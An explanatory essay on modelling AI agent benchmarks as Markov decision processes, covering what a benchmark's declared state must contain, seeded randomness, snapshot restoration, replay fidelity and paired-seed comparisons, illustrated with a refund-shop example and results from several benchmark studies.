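# Agent benchmarks as Markov decision processes: fixed seeds, starting states, deterministic replay and reproducible scores

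## Agent benchmarks, Markov decision processes and three meanings of reproducibility

An agent benchmark tests how well an AI system, called the agent, carries out tasks such as refunding a customer's order or fixing a faulty program. The agent works on each task over many steps, usually through tools like a web browser or a command line, and a program then scores what it did. Researchers and companies use the scores to compare models and decide which to deploy.

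Agent benchmarks are hard to repeat exactly because the agent changes its environment, a website may look different a week later, and a server call that failed yesterday may succeed today. Many designers therefore describe their benchmarks as Markov decision processes (MDPs), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions that goes back to the operations research of the 1950s. If the model holds, and the designers also fix the starting state and every random number, the same actions always produce the same outcome. The score may still vary if the agent chooses different actions.

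### The parts of a benchmark

A conventional test of a language model consists of questions and an answer key. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* that an agent benchmark can't be run without a goal, a set of tools, and an explicit environment with states and rules for how they change. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from, including files, databases, websites and simulated users. The harness is the program that starts the environment, passes messages between it and the agent, and calls the grader at the end. The grader, usually code but sometimes another model or a person, decides whether the agent succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks or attempts that passed.

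The word "harness" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness", the program just described, from the "agent harness", the software that lets a language model call tools. The agent harness is part of the agent, since changing it can change what the agent does.

A trajectory is the ordered record of a run's observations, actions and results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents it as one string that starts with the opening prompt and then alternates between the model's outputs, including any reasoning, and the environment's responses. The trajectory differs from the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the grader has to check whether the database contains a reservation.

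*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents WebStep, a typical recent benchmark. It has 1,800 tasks on ten websites that the researchers built and host, including a mail client, a shop and a calendar. For each run, the harness launches a browser, loads the task's data and starting state, and takes a screenshot. The agent receives the screenshot, the page's address and the conversation so far, and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness carries out the action and takes the next screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or infeasible, or after 50 turns. A verifier then checks conditions such as whether the right item is in the cart. The best of the six agents in the study, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 85.3% of the tasks.

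### The Markov decision process

An MDP has five parts, written here as (S, A, P, R, D):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P gives the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward, a number attached to each step.
- D is the starting distribution, from which the first state comes.

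Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, add to this definition a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A benchmark run ends after a limited number of steps, so the discount can be left out. Other papers, such as *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), leave out D. This omission matters little if the aim is to find the best action in every state, but it matters in a benchmark, because two laboratories that start the same task from different states are running different tests.

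The name comes from the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) stays the same whatever states and actions came before, so the present state has to include everything from the past that still affects what happens next.

For example, a customer wants a refund for an order they have paid for. The agent can call the shop's refund function or stop. Each refund call on an unrefunded order fails with probability 0.2, independently of earlier calls. The order is either *paid* or *refunded*, and the run is *closed* once the agent stops. Every run starts in *paid*.

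| Present state | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | refund | refunded | 0.8 | 0 |
| paid | refund | paid | 0.2 | 0 |
| refunded | refund | refunded | 1 | 0 |
| paid | stop | closed | 1 | 0 |
| refunded | stop | closed | 1 | 1 |

An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses actions from what it has seen. The value of a policy is its total reward averaged over the starting distribution and all the chance events in a run. Here the only reward is a 1 for stopping with the order refunded, so the value is the probability of success.

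Agent A calls the refund function once and stops, whatever the reply, so its value is 0.80. Agent B tries once more if the first call fails, so its value is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A benchmark score is an estimate of such a value. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that work in customer-management software, makes this link explicit by defining the reward as zero until the run ends and then equal to the grader's verdict.

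Agent B does not fit the textbook definition of a policy, which Ng and Jordan give as a mapping from states to actions. B calls *refund* on its first two visits to *paid* and stops on the third, so it has to count its visits. We can add the count to the state, using what Ng and Jordan call "memory variables", or let the policy depend on the whole history. The history is the natural choice for language-model agents, which usually have the conversation so far in their context.

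The grader can cause a similar difficulty. Anthropic sketches a refund task in which the agent must finish with the refund processed and the ticket resolved, and must have verified the customer's identity with a tool call. In the three-state shop, *refunded* is the same state with or without an identity check, so a reward that depends on the check would depend on the past. *CRM-Agent-Bench* solves this by adding a component to the state that records the information about the path that the grader needs, so the final verdict depends only on the final state.

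### What the agent can see

In the shop, the reply to a refund call shows which state the order is in. Most environments reveal less. A web agent, for example, sees a page but not the database behind it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by adding a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action and the new state it led to.

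Suppose the shop's connection loses one confirmation in ten, so the agent sees an error even though the refund went through. The first call can then return an error because the refund failed (probability 0.2) or because the confirmation was lost (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). After an error, the probability that the order was refunded is therefore 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. The agent has to act on that probability, which the literature calls its belief, whereas the harness can check the database.

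Repeating a run requires restoring the full state, not just the part the agent sees. Two copies of the shop can show the agent identical pages and still differ in their hidden state. Hidden state is anything that affects later outcomes but is missing from the state that the benchmark declares, saves or compares.

### How benchmark papers use the notation

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early broad benchmark for language-model agents, described the whole evaluation as a POMDP (S, A, T, R, U, O), where T is the transition function, U the space of task instructions and O the space of observations. This description covered eight very different environments, including an Ubuntu system in a container, a set of SQL databases, a card game against a programmed opponent, and lateral-thinking puzzles with an automatic host. The measure of success also differed between environments,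 from the share of tasks solved for the operating system to the share of the plot guessed for the puzzles.

The tuple has no starting distribution and does not specify whether the transition function T is deterministic or stochastic. It also describes only some of the ways a run can end. Liu and colleagues list five: normal completion, too many turns, a reply in the wrong format, an invalid action, and a history too long for the model to read. An overlong history comes from the agent, not from the state of the Ubuntu container, and the harness has to turn it into a failure.

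Papers from 2026 keep the notation with small changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tool servers that change over time, writes the transition function as T: S × A → S × O. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test on an emulated Android phone, writes T: S × A → S and gives a reward of 0 or 1. Read literally, both functions assign exactly one next state to each state and action, which means the environment is deterministic. The refund shop would not fit, because a refund call in *paid* can lead to two different states. Probably not everyone who uses this notation means to claim determinism. *KnowU-Bench* at least takes practical steps toward it by starting each task from a fixed snapshot of the phone, clearing leftover processes and interaction history, and setting the phone's clock for time-sensitive tasks.

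Chung and colleagues define WebStep as a deterministic MDP (S, A, T, ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the configuration of the task and its data. A state records where the agent is in the interface (the address, the active filters, the open windows) and which facts about the items the site has revealed so far. Actions are coarser than clicks, so typing a query and pressing a button together count as one search. The site renders every page from this state, so the harness can log the exact sequence of states without manual annotation.

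Their tuple has no reward, and the verifier takes its place. Some models found the right item but never took the final step. Chung and colleagues count such runs as successes if the agent had gathered enough information to act. A second laboratory that didn't apply this rule could reproduce every state and still report a lower score.

### Seeds, and why a fixed environment is not enough

The refund shop is an MDP and it is random, so making it repeatable requires controlling where the randomness comes from. Programs that need randomness normally use a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that produces a long sequence of numbers that look statistically random. A number called the seed determines the whole sequence, so the same generator with the same seed produces the same numbers in the same order.

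Suppose the shop draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each refund call on an unrefunded order, and the call fails if the number is below 0.2. If a seed gives 0.13 and 0.71 as the first two numbers, the first call always fails and the second always succeeds. With this seed, agent A scores 0 in every run and agent B scores 1. Fixing the seed has made the environment deterministic, but neither agent has a value of 0 or 1 in the original shop.

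Benchmarks differ in how much their seeds control. In WebStep, each task has a seed that determines the user profiles, catalogues and messages. A seed helps only if the random number generator is at the same point in its sequence when the run is repeated. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Restoring the declared settings reproduced 42 of them, and also resetting the generator before each interaction raised the number to 68.

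None of this affects the agent's own randomness. An agent C, built on a language model, might respond to an error by trying again like B half the time and giving up like A the other half. In the shop with the seed fixed as above, the first call fails in every run and a second call would succeed in every run, yet C passes only half the time. Ten runs will usually give between two and eight successes, even though nothing in the environment varies.

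*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by agents, makes the same distinction in practice. Its harness uses a single seed, 20260612, for every randomised step, and anyone can recompute the published metrics byte for byte from the released records. But even a model running on the researchers' own machine, at the setting meant to remove random choice, returned different actions for identical requests.

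### What has to repeat

A claim that a benchmark is reproducible can therefore concern the run, the verdict or the score.

Trajectory reproducibility means that a repeated run gives the identical sequence of actions and observations. Engineers need it for debugging, because an error has to recur at the same step for them to investigate its cause. In the unseeded shop, a run in which agent B meets an error, retries and succeeds recurs with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With the seed fixed, it recurs every time, because B's policy has no randomness of its own. The strictest version is the "bitwise replay" of Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which requires every token of the model's output to match. A run that worded a thought differently before the same click would fail Verma's test, even if its actions and observations were identical.

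Outcome reproducibility means that the same actions give the same final state and verdict. To check a reported result, an auditor executes the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and calls the grader again. The agent isn't run again, so its randomness doesn't affect the check. Chung and colleagues promise this kind of reproducibility for WebStep, saying that results repeat "given the same agent actions" but that full runs of hosted models may not. The environment must also reproduce its random numbers. In the unseeded shop, if agent A failed, its record consists of one refund call and a stop. When the auditor repeats that call, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the check then overturns a correct verdict.

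Matching results are weak evidence that runs took the same path. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested agents three times on each of 50 synthetic data-quality cases. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. Conversely, Liu and Lu found a pair of runs in which an identical call returned matching responses but changed the database differently. Comparing only what the agent saw would not have revealed this difference.

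Verma also describes a middle level, "task-level reproducibility", which is easy to confuse with outcome reproducibility. Task-level reproducibility means that the score stays within a tolerance after a change in how the model runs, such as new serving software, even if the model's wording differs. Outcome reproducibility is tested by holding the actions fixed and checking the environment and the grader.

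Statistical reproducibility means that repeated evaluations give the same score within a stated margin, though single runs differ. Comparing two agents requires this kind of reproducibility. If A and B each get one run in the unseeded shop, B comes out ahead with probability 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.192. They tie 77.6% of the time, and A looks better 3.2% of the time. With 100 independent runs each, A's score will usually fall within 8 points of 80% and B's within 4 points of 96%, so a second laboratory can expect to find the same order even if none of its runs match the first laboratory's. Real differences between agents are often much smaller than this 16-point gap. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that the same agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as the improvements many papers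 report.

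## What the state must contain and how a starting state is restored

Repeating a run requires restoring the environment to its starting state. Restoring the database may not be enough, because the outcome can also depend on the date, which user is logged in, or a program running in the background. Benchmark designers therefore need a way to tell whether the state they save is complete.

### A test for the declared state

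If two copies of the environment match on everything the benchmark declares as its state, but the same action can produce different results in them, the declared state is missing something that matters.

Let x be the full state of the environment, including all of its memory, and let d(x) be the part that the benchmark declares. The declared state is adequate if any two full states x and y with d(x) = d(y) give, for every action, the same probabilities for the next declared state, the observation and the reward. This is the Markov property applied to the declared state.

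Exact repetition requires a stricter version of the test, in which the results must match, not only their probabilities. The refund shop passes the first version because a call is equally likely to fail in any two copies in *paid*. It passes the stricter one only if the state also includes the position in the random number sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the Markov property from the agent's side, as the requirement that the state contain all the information needed to choose good actions. The agent can't see the position in the random number sequence, so it can't use it to choose actions, but the position is still needed to repeat the run.

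A single mismatch between two copies proves that something is missing from the state. Even a hundred matches prove little, because copies made on the same machine on the same afternoon share the date, the installed software and probably the logged-in user, so comparing them can't reveal that any of these matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, recommends testing the restore path separately. If a restored run needs a live session, an untracked local file or something an operator remembers, that dependence "identifies state that the architecture has not declared".

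### What designers leave out

Benchmarks often omit the current date from the state. A shop that accepts returns for 30 days will grant a request on day 30 and refuse the same request on day 31, even if its database hasn't changed.

Login sessions cause similar trouble. A web server may keep its list of logged-in users in memory. Copying the database to a fresh server then restores the customers and orders but not that list, so the agent's next request may bring up a login page.

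The state must include the shell's working directory, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a file. The command `rm notes.txt` deletes the file in the shell's current directory. If two containers hold the same files, but one shell is in the project folder and the other is in the backup folder, the command deletes a different file in each. Comparing the file systems beforehand would not reveal this problem.

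Caches, which are copies of data that a program keeps in memory for speed, can make a restore fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report this problem in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases already in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared the database contents after the restore. When they cleared the cached databases before restoring, all 25 restored copies in their test behaved identically. They didn't evaluate AppWorld's own functions for saving and loading, so their warning applies to people who write their own file-level snapshots.

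A snapshot of files usually misses programs running in the background and anything outside the machine. *AgentRewind* (2026), a tool that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier point, cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or changes in processes outside the workspace. Inside the workspace, it doesn't restore empty directories, most file permissions, or the history of a Git repository at the top level. Rewinding such a repository returns the files to their earlier version but leaves the agent's later commits in the log. This affects only 2 of the 82 tasks in the study, but an agent that reads the log on one of them could find work that the rewind was supposed to erase.

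Hidden state can also pass from one task to the next if the environment isn't reset between them. The results then depend on the order in which the harness runs the tasks. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, therefore requires environments to provide a reset.

### Taking the whole history as the state

A benchmark can satisfy the Markov property without identifying any of these missing pieces if the state is defined as the entire history of the run, with every observation and action so far. The next state then depends only on the present one, because the present one includes the whole past. Anything the agent hasn't seen becomes part of the transition probabilities. Almost any process is formally Markov under this definition, even a live website.

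The history is useful for describing a policy, but it doesn't help rebuild the environment. In the refund shop with the unreliable connection, the history "refund call, error" leaves a probability of about 0.29 that the refund went through, so a laboratory with only this transcript doesn't know which database to load. It can repeat the call in a fresh shop, but it can count on getting the original result only if the shop is deterministic, which is what the laboratory wanted to establish.

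*CWE-bench* (2026), in which agents repair security flaws in software, combines the two approaches. Its state is the code repository, the instruction and the interaction history. Each action changes the repository and adds its output to the history. The repository is the part a second laboratory can restore, and it is enough to check a verdict. A run passes if the known exploits no longer work and the existing tests still pass, and both checks are deterministic.

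The same state may not contain enough to continue a run from the middle. A command the agent runs may start a server or install a package outside the repository. The run also ends after an hour, so unless the history includes the time, two runs with the same repository and history can differ in whether the agent gets another action.

### Saving and rebuilding a state

Many benchmarks start each task in a container, an isolated file system in which the harness launches programs from scratch. This restores files and installed software, but not what a running program had in memory. A snapshot of a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, can include the memory, so programs resume where they left off.

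*Returning to Development States* (2026) shows that an agent's success from a restored state can depend heavily on what the snapshot covers. The study froze a coding agent's machine partway through a warehouse database task, then gave new agents 200,000 tokens each to finish it. All five agents that started from scratch failed. Five others received the first agent's code changes as a Git diff, a record of edited lines, and also failed. The verifier needed the database, which the diff did not contain. With the full snapshot, four of five agents succeeded, using only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. The fifth failed even with the database restored. The study covers only one task, with five attempts per condition, but the missing database is a clear enough reason why the diff led to worse results than the full snapshot.

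*Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, takes snapshots between tool calls, so that no call is half finished, and saves running processes together with the file system. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) keeps the applications running and swaps only a "state capsule" containing each environment's private data. This avoids restarting the applications for every task, but it works only if the capsule holds everything an action can change. Otherwise, data that a shared application keeps outside the capsule could leak from one run into another.

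*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) returns agents to earlier points in their runs. For the games Minesweeper and Sokoban, it saves and restores snapshots directly. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based simulations, have no general snapshot interface, so the harness restarts the task and replays the recorded actions up to the chosen point. Replay requires deterministic transitions and a way to reset anything outside the engine.

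Restoring a full snapshot can be faster than copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier actions. On a workload of programming tasks, *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two virtual-machine systems that took 0.84 and 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.64 and 0.42 seconds to restore it. Copying the files and repeating the actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. Only 4% of that time was spent copying, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its actions.

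### Starting states generated from a seed

A benchmark that controls its environment can also generate the starting state on demand. *CRM-Agent-Bench* does this by merging a default set of customer data with the entries a particular task requires.

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) has mock versions of 35 applications that construction firms use for their finances, such as accounting systems, payroll and bank portals. Every application has the same functions. `seed` builds the starting data, `snapshot` writes out the state, `reset` restores it, and `state_diff` lists the changes for the grader. The result of `seed` may depend only on its inputs, which are the company's data, a random seed and a time.

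The applications in CFAgentBench use a time supplied by the harness and never read the machine's clock. Each application has its own random number generator, so extra draws in the payroll system can't shift the numbers in the bank portal. Record identifiers come from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code and always gives the same code for the same data. If CFAgentBench numbered records by creation time instead, two otherwise identical runs could give the same invoice different numbers, and a recorded action that refers to the invoice by number would then fail. Snapshots list all records in a fixed order, so equal states produce equal files.

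Automated tests check that running `seed` twice produces byte-identical snapshots and that restoring a snapshot leaves the state unchanged. Srivastava also wrote an oracle, a script that performs the correct actions, for each of the 40 tasks in the main test suite. The oracle passed every task in each of three runs, both when the applications ran inside the harness and when the harness reached them over HTTP. Language models were far less consistent. The best of the three tested passed 67% of single attempts but only 38% of the tasks on all five attempts. Because the environment behaved consistently for the oracle, Srivastava attributes this variation to the servers that run the models.

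These tests can miss state that `snapshot` omits. Both snapshots come from the same function, so the omitted state is missing from both, and the oracle test checks only the score on the correct path. CFAgentBench's log of attempts to move money may be an example. In 26 of the 40 tasks, the agent fails if it makes such an attempt. The documentation says that `seed` clears this log, but describes `reset` only as restoring a snapshot. If the log is outside the snapshot, a run restored from the middle could fail because of an attempt made before the restore, even though every application was in the right state. The benchmark avoids this problem by building a fresh environment for each attempt at a task.

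WebStep, the benchmark of ten simulated websites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, generates each task together with its world. It chooses conditions, such as a price of at most 300 and a rating of at least 3.5, writes the instruction from them, and fills the site with items so that exactly one meets the conditions. On many tasks it adds decoys that look like the right item in the search results and differ from it only on their own pages. The task's seed also determines the decoys, so every laboratory gets the same ones.

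When the agent clicks, the browser passes the action to a program that computes the next state, which determines the page. The short definition of the state that Chung and colleagues give leaves out some of what the page depends on. Two copies of a site could agree on the agent's position in the interface and the facts revealed so far, but if only one had an item in the cart, their checkout pages would differ. The detailed specification of the sites adds the missing variables, including selected items, form contents and scroll position. Scroll position matters because agents click on coordinates, and the same coordinates hit a different button after scrolling.

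WebStep also avoids hidden state by using sites without session-dependent state, content that loads in the background or personalised recommendations. Chung and colleagues accept that agents may behave differently on live websites as a result.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used AgentCE-Bench, where tool calls can fail at random at a rate the experimenter sets. It has no snapshot function, so they wrote one. A fixed script continued each run with the correct actions and repeated any call that failed, up to ten attempts, and no language model took part. They chose 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task lengths, and two points in the run (one third and two thirds of the way through).

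The snapshots looked reliable with the random failures switched off. In a preliminary check on 108 states, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five clones of each, and the clones' hashes always matched. They also deliberately changed single fields in some snapshots, and the hash changed in all 45 cases, though such a check can't detect anything the snapshot never included.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then switched the failures on, at rates of 0.05 and 0.20. AgentCE-Bench draws every failure from one random stream that the whole process shares, and the snapshot did not record the run's position in it. They restored each snapshot into a new process with the same seed as the original, live run, then compared which calls failed, the final state and the grader's verdict. The table shows in how many of the 24 states they found a difference.

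| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored clones with one another, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot, stream position also restored | 0 | 0 |
| Grader's verdict, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

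In the refund shop, restored copies can all give the same result and still be wrong. Suppose the seed's first two numbers are 0.13 and 0.71. In the live run, agent B's first call draws 0.13 and fails. We then save the state, *paid*, and the fact that B has one try left. The live run continues, the second call draws 0.71, and the refund succeeds. In a copy restored with the same seed, the sequence restarts, so the second call draws 0.13 and fails. Five such copies will all fail the same way.

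Using the same seed made the restored runs hardly any more faithful. They differed in 9 and 20 of the 24 states (0.38 and 0.83), and Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that with unrelated random numbers they would have differed in about 0.45 and 0.84 of the states. When no seed was set, the clones disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so comparing them would have exposed the fault, but giving them all the same seed concealed it.

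They also repeated the test with the single fixed seed that AgentCE-Bench's runner uses and found differences in 18 and 24 states. These counts are less informative because using one seed for everything produced only four distinct live runs among the 24 states.

Recording the position in the random number stream and restoring it with the snapshot removed every difference. This identifies the cause, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that it doesn't prove the state is complete. For example, AgentCE-Bench's runner executes several tasks in parallel threads that share one stream, so the order in which the threads draw numbers could also matter.

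None of this affected the grader's verdicts, because the script kept retrying until each call succeeded, so a comparison of verdicts alone would have shown perfect agreement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the differences would change a language model's behaviour, but they probably sometimes would. In the example above, agent B has only one try left, so its verdict changes from success to failure. A model may also give up after an error or switch to another tool.

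Comparing clones with one another is therefore the wrong check, because a restore procedure can give the same result every time without reproducing the state the run was in. The restored copy has to match something that did not come from the snapshot, such as the live run or a state rebuilt by executing the recorded actions from the start.

Hashing the instructions for rebuilding a state doesn't verify the state itself either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined TRACE, a dataset of AppWorld runs continued from 590 intermediate points. Its harness reaches each point by executing recorded code, then compares hashes of the task and the code. Matching hashes prove that two runs used the same task and code, but not that they reached the same state.

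*NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for cyber defence, comes closer to what is needed. Every run has its own random number generator, and log timestamps count from a start date that depends on the seed. Its automated tests check runs against the stored fingerprint of a reference trajectory and hash everything the agents can observe. They also alternate between two environments in one process to check that neither affects the other. Environments that share a random stream, as in AgentCE-Bench, should fail that last test.

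### What the notation commits a builder to

CFAgentBench has one of the more careful reset procedures among these benchmarks, and Srivastava describes it without writing down an MDP. *MCPEvol-Bench* gives a seven-part tuple but describes S only as "the state space". A tuple like this one is largely decorative, because no observation could contradict a state space whose contents are unspecified.

Defining a benchmark as a Markov decision process sets requirements for its code. A snapshot must save every variable in the state space S. If the starting distribution allows only one state, every reset must produce that state. If the transition function gives a single next state for each state and action, the code may not depend on a clock or random stream outside S.

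A benchmark can state the equation without meeting the obligation. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business environments, states that its transitions are deterministic. It concludes that runs are reproducible from a fixed seed and sequence of actions, because the environment executes each transition rather than having a learned model predict it. That reason is too weak, since AgentCE-Bench also executes its transitions and its restored runs still went wrong. The equation does make the claim refutable, because two equal states that lead to different successors after the same action would disprove it.

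*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows with an MDP tuple specific enough to check. Its state has four parts: the data in the business software, the private state of a simulated customer, the log of events that the grader needs, and whether the run is still active. At the start, the log is empty and the other three parts have fixed values. An auditor therefore knows that a reset must clear the log, whereas it remains unclear whether a reset must clear the log of money transfers in CFAgentBench.

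## Fixed seeds: turning a stochastic environment into a deterministic one

Runs that start from the same state can still differ if the environment behaves at random. Every run in the refund shop starts in *paid*, but one refund call in five fails. Fixing the seed of the random number generator removes this variation. In 2000, Ng and Jordan showed how to rewrite a random MDP or POMDP as one with deterministic transitions. Their method, PEGASUS, searches for good policies in simulated tasks by testing every candidate on the same random numbers. Benchmark designers can compare agents the same way.

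### Moving the randomness into the starting state

Ordinary simulation code takes a state and an action, draws a random number, and returns the next state. Ng and Jordan remove the random number generator and make the number a third input. This gives a function g(s, a, p), where s is the state, a is the action, and p is a number between 0 and 1. If p is uniformly distributed, g must return each next state with the probability that the original MDP assigns to it. In the refund shop, g(*paid*, refund, p) is *paid* if p is below 0.2 and *refunded* otherwise. Every other move in the shop has a certain outcome, so g does not depend on p there.

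PEGASUS then makes the random numbers part of the state. The enlarged state is (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …), the ordinary state followed by an endless list of numbers. An action a takes the environment from (s, p₁, p₂, …) to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …), using up the first number on the list. If the list begins with 0.13 and 0.71, agent B, which retries once, goes through these states:

| Present state | Action | Next state |
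|---|---|---|
| (paid, 0.13, 0.71, p₃, …) | refund | (paid, 0.71, p₃, …) |
| (paid, 0.71, p₃, …) | refund | (refunded, p₃, …) |
| (refunded, p₃, …) | stop | (closed, p₄, …) |

These transitions are deterministic. The only randomness is in the starting distribution, which draws the ordinary starting state as before and fills the list with independent, uniformly distributed numbers. A snapshot that saves *paid* but not the rest of the list is therefore incomplete. The AgentCE-Bench snapshots had this fault.

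Every policy has the same value in the new model as in the old one. At each step, the first number on the list is uniform and independent of everything that has happened before, so the ordinary state changes with its original probabilities. Agents A and B, for example, still have values of 0.80 and 0.96.

This argument holds only if the agent can't see the list. An agent that could read it would know in advance which calls would fail, and an agent that trains repeatedly on one seed may in effect memorise the list.

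### Scenarios

Ng and Jordan call a starting state together with its list of random numbers a scenario. To estimate a policy's value, they draw m scenarios, run the policy once in each, and average the total rewards. A deterministic policy always gets the same estimate on the same scenarios. In practice the list can be finite, because a run limited to 50 steps uses only 50 numbers, and a seed is enough to regenerate them.

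The refund shop has three kinds of scenario as far as agents A and B are concerned:

| First two numbers | Share of scenarios | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ at least 0.2 | 0.80 | succeeds | succeeds |
| p₁ below 0.2, p₂ at least 0.2 | 0.16 | fails | succeeds |
| both below 0.2 | 0.04 | fails | fails |

A few scenarios can be enough to find a good policy. Ng and Jordan used 30 to find policies for riding a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They repeated the search ten times and tested each policy on 50 new rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometres.

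They also proved that, if the set of actions is finite, the number of scenarios needed to evaluate all the policies in a class accurately depends on how varied the policies are, not on the size of the environment. Variety matters because, with enough different policies, one will do well on the chosen scenarios by luck.

Language-model agents can write almost any text, so their set of actions is practically unlimited, and with unlimited actions the guarantee can fail even for very simple policies. Ng and Jordan constructed an example in which every action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, but each action gives 1 on a different half of the possible values of p. For any finite set of scenarios, some action gives 1 in all of them, so its estimated value is 1, although the true value of every action is 0.

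Something similar could happen in the refund shop if each call included a written reason and the code used that text to help generate the random number. Every wording would still have an 80% chance of success. But on 30 fixed seeds, about one wording in 800 would succeed every time, and a developer who tried enough prompts could find it.

### What the environment must expose

PEGASUS works only if the experimenter can supply the environment's random numbers. Ng and Jordan point out that most simulation programs qualify, because they get their randomness from calls to a random number generator. A physical simulation generally doesn't qualify, even if it can be reset to any state. An engineer can put a robot arm back in its starting position, but can't reproduce the small variations in friction and air movement from the previous run.

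Seeding the harness's own random number generator doesn't make a live payment service deterministic. Whether a call times out may depend on the service's load and on what other customers are doing, and the harness can't pass in a seed that fixes the outcome. Some model providers do accept a seed, but it may not be enough to make outputs repeatable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) passed a seed to its provider with every request, and the outputs still varied.

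Local code can also bypass the seed. A single call to the computer's own clock or random number generator can make two runs with the same seed differ. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) requires agents to get both the time and random numbers from the environment's interface instead.

*NetForge RL*, the cyber-defence simulator, follows these rules closely. In each run, an attacker moves through a simulated company network while three agents defend different parts of it. The simulator adds random harmless traffic, such as logins, so that the defenders can't treat every event as an attack. It gives each run its own random number generator, and when the harness calls `reset(seed)`, it also reseeds every component that keeps its own state.

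The timestamps in *NetForge RL* have to depend on the seed because the defenders see the network through its logs. The simulator converts the text of each log entry into a vector of numbers, so a timestamp from the real clock could change what the defenders observe. The fingerprint of a stored reference run also helps detect changes to the code. If a developer adds one random draw near the start of a run, the later draws from that generator shift, and the fingerprint will probably no longer match.

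### Comparing agents on the same random numbers

Running two agents on the same seeds can make their comparison more precise. Let X be agent B's result in one run and Y agent A's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much the two results rise and fall together. A result that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), so Var X = 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384 and Var Y = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the agents run on independent seeds, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 0.1984.

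On shared seeds, B succeeds whenever A does, so both succeed with probability 0.80. The covariance is 0.80 − 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.032, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.1984 − 2 × 0.032 = 0.1344. In the table of scenarios, the difference is 1 in 16% of scenarios and 0 in the rest, which gives the same variance, 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344.

The average difference over n pairs of runs has a standard error of √(Var(X − Y)/n). Reaching a standard error of 0.02, or two percentage points, takes 0.1984 / 0.0004 = 496 pairs with independent seeds and 336 with shared seeds, about a third fewer.

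Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers. It can reduce the variance of a comparison far more when the two results are strongly correlated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds. Across three policy objectives, the correlations between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, compared with 0.41 for A and B in the refund shop. For one objective, Sharma estimated that the basic income reduced an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when Sharma treated the same runs as independent. However, Sharma's seeds also controlled how the policies were trained, whereas the seed of an agent benchmark usually controls only the environment.

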